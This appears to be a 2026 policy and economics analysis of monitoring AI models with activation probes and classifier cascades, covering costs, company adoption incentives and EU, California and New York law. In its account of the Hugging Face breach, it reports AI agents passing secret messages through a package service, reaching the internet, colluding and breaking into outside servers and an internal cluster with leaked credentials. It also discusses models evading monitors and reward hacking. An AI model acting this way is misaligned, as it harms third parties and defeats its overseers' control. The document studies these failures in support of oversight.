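The last stages can be very expensive per case. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on access to AI models while investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so model access cost around $300 per transcript. If one exchange in a million led to work on that scale, that work would cost more than running the probes on all million exchanges.

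#### When flags are common

Anthropic measured the 5.5% on ordinary traffic, nearly all of it harmless. The rate would be much higher for a monitor looking for something common, such as agents cheating on their tasks. If half of all runs involved cheating, about the lowest rate Goodfire found, a probe that caught 93% of those and flagged 5.5% of the honest ones would escalate 49% of runs. The premium cascade would then cost about $98,700 per million runs, half the cost of running the premium monitor on all of them. A company would do better to act on the probe's score directly, or to send only a sample of the flagged runs to the second monitor.

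### Longer exchanges

A price per exchange is useful only if exchanges are similar in length, and agents' exchanges can be very long. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes one user's test in which 115 requests used 13.64 million prompt tokens, or about 119,000 each. Reading a request that long at the full price of Opus 4.7 would cost 59 cents, so the premium second stage would add about $33,000 per million exchanges instead of $11,000.

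Much of that text is repeated, because each request contains the conversation so far. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the cost of a text monitor as the price per input token times the tokens it reads, plus the price per output token times the tokens it writes. The input cost grows in proportion to the length of the conversation if the monitor reads each message once, but with the square of the number of messages if it rereads everything at each step.

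For 20 messages of 1,000 tokens each, reading every message once takes 20,000 tokens. Rereading the conversation after each message takes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens

which is more than ten times as many. Caching makes this much cheaper. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text that Opus 4.7 has recently processed, and a quarter more than the normal price to store new text for five minutes. With those rates, rereading costs about 2.2 times as much as reading once, provided that the messages follow each other quickly enough.

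Probes have their largest cost advantage in long agent sessions. A probe that keeps a running score only has to score the new tokens, whereas without one a company would need to check the whole history before each action.

### A million exchanges a day, and a billion

The next table gives the annual bill for two services, in millions of dollars.

| Cost | 1 million a day, cheap second monitor | 1 million a day, premium second monitor | 1 billion a day, cheap second monitor | 1 billion a day, premium second monitor |
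|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Probes | 0.07 | 0.07 | 68 | 68 |
| Second monitor | 0.11 | 4.0 | 109 | 4,015 |
| Human review | 0.37 | 0.37 | 365 | 365 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.18 | 0.18 | 182 | 182 |
| Total | 5.7 | 9.6 | 729 | 4,635 |

With a million exchanges a day, engineering makes up 87% of the total if the second monitor is cheap and 52% if it is premium. The company would save little by finding a cheaper probe but could save a lot by sharing the engineering with other monitoring projects. Sharing is easier with probes than with most monitors. Once the software can read activations, adding another probe takes little training and almost no extra computation, as Goodfire notes of the Rakuten system.

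At a billion exchanges a day, engineering adds little to the bill, since even a team ten times as large would cost only $50 million a year. With a cheap second monitor, human review is half the bill, and hiring the reviewers would be at least as hard as paying them. Reviewing 0.01% of exchanges means 100,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, compared with about two for the smaller service. A company of this size would have to group cases by account or review a smaller share.

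A premium second monitor accounts for 87% of the bill. The $4 billion a year is an estimate based on list prices, and a company that runs its own models would pay less. That $4 billion is about 16% of the estimated cost of serving Kimi K3. By comparison, Anthropic's cascade, which uses a small trained classifier as its second stage, adds roughly 1% to 5%. For a very large service, developing such a classifier is probably the best way to save money.

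The estimated cost of the probes could be far off without changing these conclusions. Goodfire's four probes add less than 2% latency. If they used 2% of the hardware, they would cost about $1,340 per million exchanges instead of $185. That would still be an eighth of what the premium monitor costs at a 5.5% escalation rate, but it would make probes the largest expense for the billion-a-day service with a cheap second monitor.

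### When building probes pays for itself

*Doomed from the Start* (2026), a study of probes that stop failing agents early to save computation, gives a simple rule for this. Divide the one-time cost of the probe by the net saving on each run, and the result is the number of runs needed to break even. If the net saving is zero or negative, the probe never pays for itself. The same rule works for annual costs:

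break-even volume = F / (a − b)

Here a is the cost per exchange of the alternative and b is the cost per exchange of the cascade. Human review and wrongful refusals drop out if they are the same for both. Against the cheap monitor on everything, the calculation is

$5 million / ($5,420 − $483) ≈ 1,013

The result is in millions of exchanges a year, because the prices are per million, and comes to about 2.8 million a day.

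| Alternative | Its cost per million exchanges | Second monitor in the cascade | Daily volume above which the cascade is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium monitor on everything | $200,000 | Premium | 73,000 |
| Premium monitor on a 5% sample | $10,000 | Cheap | 1.4 million |
| Cheap monitor on everything | $5,420 | Cheap | 2.8 million |
| Premium monitor on a 1% sample | $2,000 | Cheap | 9 million |
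| Premium monitor on a 5% sample | $10,000 | Premium | Never |
| Cheap monitor on a 5% sample | $271 | Cheap | Never |

These break-even volumes are proportional to the assumed engineering cost. If the team cost $2 million instead of $5 million, the cascade would cost less than running the cheap monitor on every exchange once volume reached 1.1 million exchanges a day. The engineering cost makes the cascade more expensive below the break-even volume, while above it the savings depend mainly on the price of the alternative monitor.

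In the two "never" rows, sampling covers 5% of exchanges and the cascade's second monitor reads 5.5%, so the cascade is more expensive even before engineering costs. Sampling can be cheaper still if the reviews run overnight, when Doubleword charges half the normal price for Kimi K3. With a 50% discount on the premium monitor, the 1.4 million in the table would rise to 3 million.

The cheaper option, reading a 5% sample, also catches far fewer harmful exchanges. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten exchanges in a million are harmful and the premium monitor recognises 95% of the harmful ones it reads. A 5% sample would catch about one harmful exchange in every two million exchanges, at a cost of $21,000 each. A premium cascade whose probe catches 93% of harmful exchanges would find nearly nine in every million, at about $1,270 each. Engineering costs raise that to $2,800 for a service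 with a million exchanges a day. By this measure, the cascade is better value for services with more than about 78,000 exchanges a day. These figures understate the value of sampling against persistent abusers.

### Buying a classifier instead

A small company can avoid most of the engineering by paying another firm to classify its text. In September 2026, the start-up TypeSafe launched Jev, a model that returns a choice, a score or a probability instead of text. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports paying 32 cents to check 9,081 product matches with Jev for a price-comparison task, or $35 per million matches.

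That is less than a fifth of Goodfire's price for probes, but a product match is much shorter than a conversation with an agent. If each match took 200 tokens and the price rose in proportion to length, a million exchanges of 20,000 tokens would cost about $3,500. A company that could use that classifier instead would need about 4.5 million exchanges a day for building its own probes to pay off.

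There is less reason to trust Jev with security. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran it on 220,297 agent actions, and it flagged 1.73% of them as dangerous. He found it useful for sorting actions but wouldn't rely on it to keep agents secure. Sending every flagged action to the premium monitor would cost another $3,460 per million actions, so here too the second stage could cost as much as the first or far more.

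Goodfire's own results show that a small text classifier can be good enough for a narrow task. In the Rakuten project, a text classifier trained for the purpose found as many pieces of personal information as the best probes when the test required exact boundaries, and more when partial matches counted. It was also a much smaller model than the one the probes ran on. But such a classifier is less flexible than probes, because to detect something new, a company must retrain it without making it worse at its old task, or train and run a second one.

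Companies can also buy the probes. If a service paid Goodfire's $185 and spent $200,000 a year (another assumption) connecting the probes to its software, a cascade with the cheap monitor would cost less than running that monitor on every exchange above about 111,000 exchanges a day. Justifying a $5 million team would take 25 times that volume. The service would still have to run the model itself or use a host that gives the probes access to the model's activations.

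## How do AI companies decide whether to adopt it?

A company has a financial reason to add an internal monitor when the monitor costs less than the combined value of the losses it prevents, the releases it makes possible and the savings on other monitors. A large company that already runs a text classifier on all its traffic can justify a probe by the savings alone. A company with no monitor has to justify a probe mainly by the harm it prevents, and much of that harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company.

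### The adoption inequality

The company should adopt the monitor if

expected loss avoided + value of releases permitted + savings on other monitors > added cost

The added cost covers engineering, computation, human review and wrongful refusals. The expected loss avoided in a year is

p × H × d × s

where p is the chance of a serious incident, H is the total harm it would cause, d is the share of such incidents that the new monitor would stop and existing safeguards would not, and s is the share of the harm that the company itself would bear.

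A service with a million exchanges a day might already run a cheap text monitor on all of them, at about $2 million a year. Putting a probe in front of the monitor would save $1.8 million of that, but the engineers would cost $5 million. The first two terms would have to cover the remaining $3.2 million. At a billion exchanges a day, the same change would save $1.8 billion, and the company could ignore the other terms.

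A service of the smaller size with no monitor would pay about $5.7 million a year for the whole cascade. Suppose it faces a 10% yearly chance of an incident that does $100 million of harm, and the cascade would stop 80% of such incidents. The cascade would then prevent an average of $8 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs. But if the company would bear only 30% of that harm, adopting the cascade would save it only $2.4 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to do so. The company would have to bear about 71% of the harm to break even.

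Profit from an earlier launch can close that gap. At 6.7 cents per exchange, the smaller service takes in $67,000 a day. If half of that is profit, the missing $3.3 million is about 99 days' profit, so the cascade would pay for itself if it let the service launch 99 days sooner. At the same price and profit margin, a service with a billion exchanges a day would earn the cascade's full yearly cost of $729 million in 22 days.

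The incident figures here are invented. AI companies give reasons for their decisions but don't publish estimates of the losses they expect to avoid, so outsiders have to infer how much each term mattered.

### Who bears the harm

How much of the harm falls on the AI company depends on who gets hurt. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can cancel the contract or sue. If someone uses the model to rob a third party, the victim has no contract to cancel and may never learn which model the thief used. The harm then reaches the company only through lawsuits, regulation, bad publicity and its own staff's concern for the victims.

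The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a clear example of harm to outsiders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked. But the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took some private data, and collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's internal systems. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for later attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models.

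OpenAI did bear some of the harm itself. Its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company paused part of its training, moved staff to security and accepted what it describes as "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that expects to stop work after an incident has more reason to prevent one, even if all the direct victims are outsiders.

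The same imbalance affects how strictly a company sets a monitor after adopting it. A wrongful refusal annoys a paying user, while a missed attack mostly hurts someone else. A company that considers only its own losses refuses a request when

q × s × H > (1 − q) × L

where q is the probability that the request is harmful, H is now the harm from answering it, and L is the business lost through a wrongful refusal. Suppose H is $100,000 and L is $1. A company that bears all the harm would refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeded about one in 100,000. A company that bears 1% of it would wait until the chance reached one in 1,000.

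A stricter monitor is not always better for the public, because refusals can also harm outsiders. OpenAI has restricted the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges this will prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. The losses of people whose systems stay unprotected don't appear in OpenAI's accounts either.

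### What the companies decided, and why

| Decision | Reason the company has given | Inference from the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic put a probe in front of its text classifier for weapons content | The earlier system's computing cost and refusals limited its use | Savings were enough to decide |
| Google deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini | Probes cost far less than language-model monitors and have comparable accuracy | At that price, even moderate detection was worthwhile |
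| OpenAI added probes to its misuse filter for GPT-5.6 | Stronger protection against cyber abuse | Expected losses or releases counted for more than savings |
| OpenAI made probes the first layer of its internal monitoring | Layered monitoring lets staff intervene before an incident escalates | Probes make it affordable to cover all internal traffic |

The inference about Anthropic is the best supported. Its safety policy already called for protection against weapons misuse on its riskier models, so the company had accepted the cost of some kind of monitor before it considered a probe. Replacing the small text classifier with a probe then cut the system's cost to about an eighth, and Anthropic could make that change without a new estimate of the harm from a weapons attack.

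Google's reasoning is harder to reconstruct. Kramár and colleagues compare probes with language models that would have been very expensive to run on all traffic, but Google may never have intended to run one. If the alternative was no monitor, the probe saved no money, and Google must have valued stopping the attacks it would catch. Because the probe costs very little to run, that value didn't have to be large.

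OpenAI kept its text classifier when it added probes to the misuse filter, so its costs rose. The timing suggests that OpenAI added the probes in response to its models' growing abilities. It first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. A more capable model raises both the likely harm from an attack and the profit from a release, so the first two terms of the inequality grow together.

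### The breach that no monitor was watching

OpenAI already had a capable monitor when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it wasn't running on the test where the attack began.

In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's network. Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another there by writing files and directory names. They also found ways to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them.

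| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message in Artifactory during a training run | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team noticed messages and internet access in late May |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage | OpenAI opened a security incident and later rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | |
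| 10–12 July | Shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, then broke into its servers | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and said so publicly |

The alert on 19 July came from ordinary security software, which detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not of any ExploitGym runs. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, which would have been about nine days before the actual alert.

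This estimate may overstate the monitor's ability. Before reviewing its past training runs, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve a monitor's detection of these kinds of behaviour, and it doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the system it tested on the breach. But the agents did little to hide what they were doing. One wrote that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that "This is arguably unauthorized," which even a weak monitor should have been able to flag.

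OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off refusals and blocking, but not to leave out a monitor that only alerts staff, which doesn't change what the agents can do in the test.

Extending an existing monitor to more activity can catch far more incidents than improving its detection rate. Suppose a monitor runs on 90% of a company's internal activity and catches 95% of the incidents there, but half of all incidents happen in the other 10%. The monitor catches 47.5% of all incidents. Raising its detection rate to 99% would increase that share to 49.5%, while running it everywhere at the original rate would increase the share to 95%.

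Tests of dangerous abilities are a likely place for incidents because companies deliberately remove other protections during them. In experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction in p, in the inequality, makes a monitor worth a hundredth as much. If the cascade in the earlier example prevented $8 million of harm a year without those protections, it would prevent $80,000 with them. A company that monitors its customers' traffic but not its own tests may therefore be spending money where it prevents less harm.

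OpenAI could also have started by monitoring the riskiest part of the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Monitoring only them would have covered 22% of the test, but would probably have cost more than 22% of full monitoring because the agents behind the breach used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning.

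The team that saw the first signs in May didn't get the information to the people handling the July outage, who restarted the tests without knowing about the message board. A probe's score would not have helped either if it had gone to the wrong team.

### OpenAI's layered system

After the breach, OpenAI extended its reasoning monitors to all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers every internal or external workload that uses tools. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards because of the breach and Astra's expected abilities.

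In October, OpenAI described its current system for monitoring internal traffic. The system has four automated layers, starting with activation probes (layer 0), and a human response comes after the fourth. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic for anything it missed, and has people try to evade it.

By OpenAI's own account, a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning would have been sufficient, so the breach doesn't show that this system needed probes. A better argument for probes is that they reduce the computation needed for broad monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the blog thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. Computers that are reading transcripts can't train models, so for a company short of hardware, the saving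 from a probe is worth more than the price of the electricity. OpenAI hasn't said how much computation its layer 0 saves.

False alarms can be expensive inside a company too. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and 0.01% of them raised a false severe alert, it would page staff ten times a day. The layers between the probes and the staff exist largely to reduce the number of false alerts that reach staff.

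### When written reasoning shows less

The agents in July described their plans in plain words. Monitors that read reasoning depend on such descriptions, which show signs of becoming less reliable.

In September 2026, reports suggested that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a model passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a model can do more of its thinking in activations and less in text. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes experts' worry that this is a step towards models with opaque reasoning. Kahn also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has committed to keeping the written reasoning interpretable. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, safety researchers say that Astra does reason less in visible text. The chief scientist had co-written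 a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

The trend doesn't seem to depend on one design. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. If so, this ability will grow whenever developers build a better base model, even if they don't want it to.

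The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests where the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that checked only their actions more often than earlier models did.

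This raises the value of reading internals, because d in the inequality counts only what other safeguards miss. If a text monitor catches a share t of incidents and a probe catches a share a of the remainder, the probe adds

(1 − t) × a

Suppose the probe catches half of what the text monitor misses. When the text monitor catches 90%, the probe adds 5 percentage points, for a total of 95%. If the text monitor's share falls to 60%, the probe adds 20 points, for a total of 80%. The company then has a stronger reason to buy the probe, even though it is less safe overall.

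Relying on probes instead of written reasoning assumes that the probes will keep working as the reasoning moves out of the text. Goodfire found that probes caught some cheating that reasoning monitors missed, which is encouraging, though Goodfire sells the probes. The UK institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. A company would be taking a considerable risk if it let written reasoning deteriorate because it had bought probes.

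### Monitoring as a condition of release

The value of releases was once the most speculative term in the inequality, but it became more concrete in 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on new models for safety reasons.

OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and held back a larger run. It says it restarted a large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. It also rates Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI lists universal monitoring, stricter isolation and encryption among the measures it took to secure internal work on Astra and similar models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also presents monitoring as one of several protections, including sandboxes during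 research and blocking safeguards.

Anthropic has linked releases to monitoring more directly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If better filters end the pause a week sooner, Anthropic gains a week of the additional profit from a new model.

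Crediting all of that profit to probes would be wrong. Neither company has said that a lack of internal monitoring is delaying its models. When a release depends on several safeguards, it has to wait until the last one is ready. If the filters need four more weeks and isolating the test machines needs six, finishing the filters in two weeks would not make the release any earlier.

### Refusals and trade secrets

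Wrongful refusals can outweigh every other cost if they drive away large customers. The smaller service in the examples refuses about 182,500 requests a year, which costs little at $1 each. But if one refusal in 1,000 lost the company $50,000 of yearly profit from a business customer, the total loss would be $9.1 million, more than the cascade's entire estimated cost. Security firms and biology laboratories are the customers most likely to trigger a monitor and may also be among the most valuable. A company that sells mainly to them has a reason to monitor less, or to spend more on the second check.

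Secrecy about model designs can also make it harder to use an outside supplier. The length of an activation vector reveals a model's width, and a probe that reads every layer reveals how many layers there are. Developers guard such details, and Anthropic withheld the exact overhead of some of its monitors to protect them. A developer with a secret architecture will probably hesitate to send activations to an outside firm, so it has to build its own probes or let the supplier's engineers work under its confidentiality rules. This is an inference from how probes work, as the companies haven't cited it as a reason for rejecting a supplier. The extra expense hardly matters to Google or OpenAI but could determine whether a small developer adopts monitoring.

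Secrecy also makes it hard for customers to judge the monitoring. A business that buys access to a closed model can't read the model's activations, run its own probe or check the provider's, so it is unlikely to pay extra for the protection.

### Customers who forbid data retention

A probe needs no stored text, so it can work for customers who require an AI company to keep none of their prompts or responses. The restriction still limits the later stages of monitoring, because the company can't look for misuse spread over many requests or read a flagged case the next day.

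Anthropic's product for these customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public testing in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) describes how it works in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the conversations for patterns across requests, such as an agent that passes parts of an attack to other agents and keeps stolen passwords between sessions. When they find one, they create a report called a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can then collect the report and investigate. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

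The customer pays for storage, but the cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. At four bytes per token, a million exchanges a day of 20,000 tokens each would take up 80 gigabytes a day. Keeping the most recent 30 days would require 2.4 terabytes, or about $48 a month at an assumed two cents per gigabyte. Reading the data would cost extra. Customers who refuse retention evidently care much more about confidentiality than about sums of this size.

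The design works well when the customer is the likely victim, such as when an employee misuses the service or an agent breaks into the company's own database, because the customer then has a strong reason to investigate. It works less well when the customer is dishonest, because Anthropic's staff can't read the evidence to confirm a suspicion. Anthropic also isn't allowed to use the data to train classifiers, so an attack that a probe misses at such a customer can't be used to train the next version.

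On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's systems. A developer that sells through several clouds must therefore make its monitoring work on each one, which multiplies the engineering work for any monitor that has to run inside the serving software.

### Hosts of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company that hosts one can read every activation and has no secret architecture to protect. It can also buy probes instead of developing them. At Goodfire's price, probes would add about 0.3% to the cost of serving Kimi K3.

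Yet every term on the left side of the inequality is small for a host. The weights are already public, so a monitor doesn't make a new release possible. A host that doesn't run a text classifier can't save anything by replacing it with a monitor. Several hosts may offer the same model, and one that refuses more requests or charges more can lose customers to the others. If a user misuses the model, the press may blame its developer before the host. Hosts have said little about their reasons, so these are inferences from the market's structure.

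Monitoring by a single host also prevents less harm, because an abuser can move. If a monitor catches 90% of abusers and 90% of those caught continue elsewhere, it stops only

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 9%

of the abuse. An abuser with enough hardware doesn't need a host at all. Customers of a closed model have fewer places to go if the provider blocks them, since they would have to find another model that is equally capable.

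Hosts have more reason to pay for monitoring when the harm falls on their own customers. A business that uses an agent to write software may choose a host that can tell it whether the agent has cheated on its tests. The commercial products fit this pattern. Goodfire promotes its probes for detecting reward hacking, and its work for Rakuten protected the personal information of that company's users. In both cases the buyer has a direct interest in the result, whereas the victim of a cyberattack has no say in which monitor the attacker's host installs.

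That gap will matter more as open-weight models improve. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon be about as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

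## What do present laws and company policies require?

No law in force in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to read its models' activations. EU rules come closest to requiring companies to monitor deployed models, but they don't specify how. The largest developers promise more specific monitoring in their own safety policies, which they can change.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
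|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations of training computation | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Almost the same group as in California |
| Duty closest to monitoring | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
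| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

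### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large effects across the EU from the most capable models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the law presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, and that the European Commission can also designate a model as having it. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the providers of these models to test them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention monitors, classifiers or activations.

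The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

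The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires safety measures that are "appropriate" and robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. One of its eight examples is "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", so a text classifier is a recognised way to comply. In principle, a company could also comply without any such monitor if its other measures, such as training the model to refuse and restricting access to vetted users, were strong enough.

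A separate measure requires "post-market monitoring" from a model's release until its retirement, including when a company uses its own model in its own products. The purpose is to gather information about risk, and a company can comply even if it cannot stop any responses. The suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving logging. A sampled check would fit this duty well.

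The last method on that list comes closest to internal monitoring because it covers aspects of a model that outsiders can't see, such as "hidden chains-of-thought". Activations would fit that description, but the code mentions them only in an appendix on testing, which gives evaluators access to "model activations" where appropriate.

The Commission could argue that probes are compulsory. According to the code's preamble, appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run probes. But Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" so that established best practice can be enough, and the preamble also allows other methods that achieve equal or better safety. A company whose text classifier resists jailbreaks as well as a probe cascade would have a good defence. Relying mainly on a small sample would be harder to defend, because sampling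 usually misses any given harmful answer.

The code requires companies to disclose how they monitor. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report describing all its safety measures and their limitations. The report must also cover material changes in the risks, such as written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. A company whose reasoning monitor is becoming less useful may therefore have to report this, even though no rule requires it to install a probe instead.

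#### Enforcement since August

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

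The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and delayed some of its rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These questions could lead the Commission to examine internal monitoring more closely, but so far it has only asked for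 information.

### Reporting deadlines start with discovery

Signatories of the EU code must report an incident within two days if their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

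OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face until 20 or 21 July. If the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's deadline for reporting it was 25 or 26 July, about two weeks after the break-in. A working monitor might have started the reporting period before the agents got in, or made a report unnecessary. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

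Deadlines of this kind give a company little reason to look harder for incidents, since it doesn't have to report those it never notices. Samwald and colleagues anticipate part of this problem in their preamble. They warn that by the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented", and they call for processes that record such information beforehand. The code doesn't specify how much traffic these processes must cover.

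### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard, so a company can use a text classifier, a sampled check or a probe, provided it does what it promised in its framework. A company that promised to classify all traffic in real time would break the law if it checked only a sample.

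California's statute mentions monitoring in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach had no reported casualties or damage on that scale, so whether the developer had to report it under California law would probably depend on whether the agents' behaviour counted as this kind of deception.

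The 15-day period starts when the incident is discovered, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The statute also sets up a confidential channel to the state, through which large developers submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal gaps like the one in OpenAI's testing, where no reasoning monitor was running, but only if the company examined that part of its work. From January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services must also report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

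New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, follows California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For monitoring, the main remaining difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

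AEI defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In monitoring, for example, if a 2025 law had required separate text classifiers, it would have locked in a system that Anthropic replaced within a year with one costing about a twenty-ninth as much. But because each company chooses its own standard, a careful company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

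The fines also differ. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If the company put the yearly chance of each fine at 1%, the expected costs would be $6 million and $10,000 a year. The first would roughly cover the smaller service's whole monitoring cascade in the earlier examples, which costs $5.7 million a year, while the second wouldn't cover one engineer's salary. These expected costs are a reason to run a monitor only if running the service without one would break the law.

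#### Companies outside these laws

California and New York regulate companies that train models, and the EU regulates companies that place models on the market. A company that only hosts another developer's open-weight model usually falls outside all three laws. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. These laws therefore add little to the weak commercial incentive that hosts have to monitor misuse.

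#### Could federal law replace the state laws?

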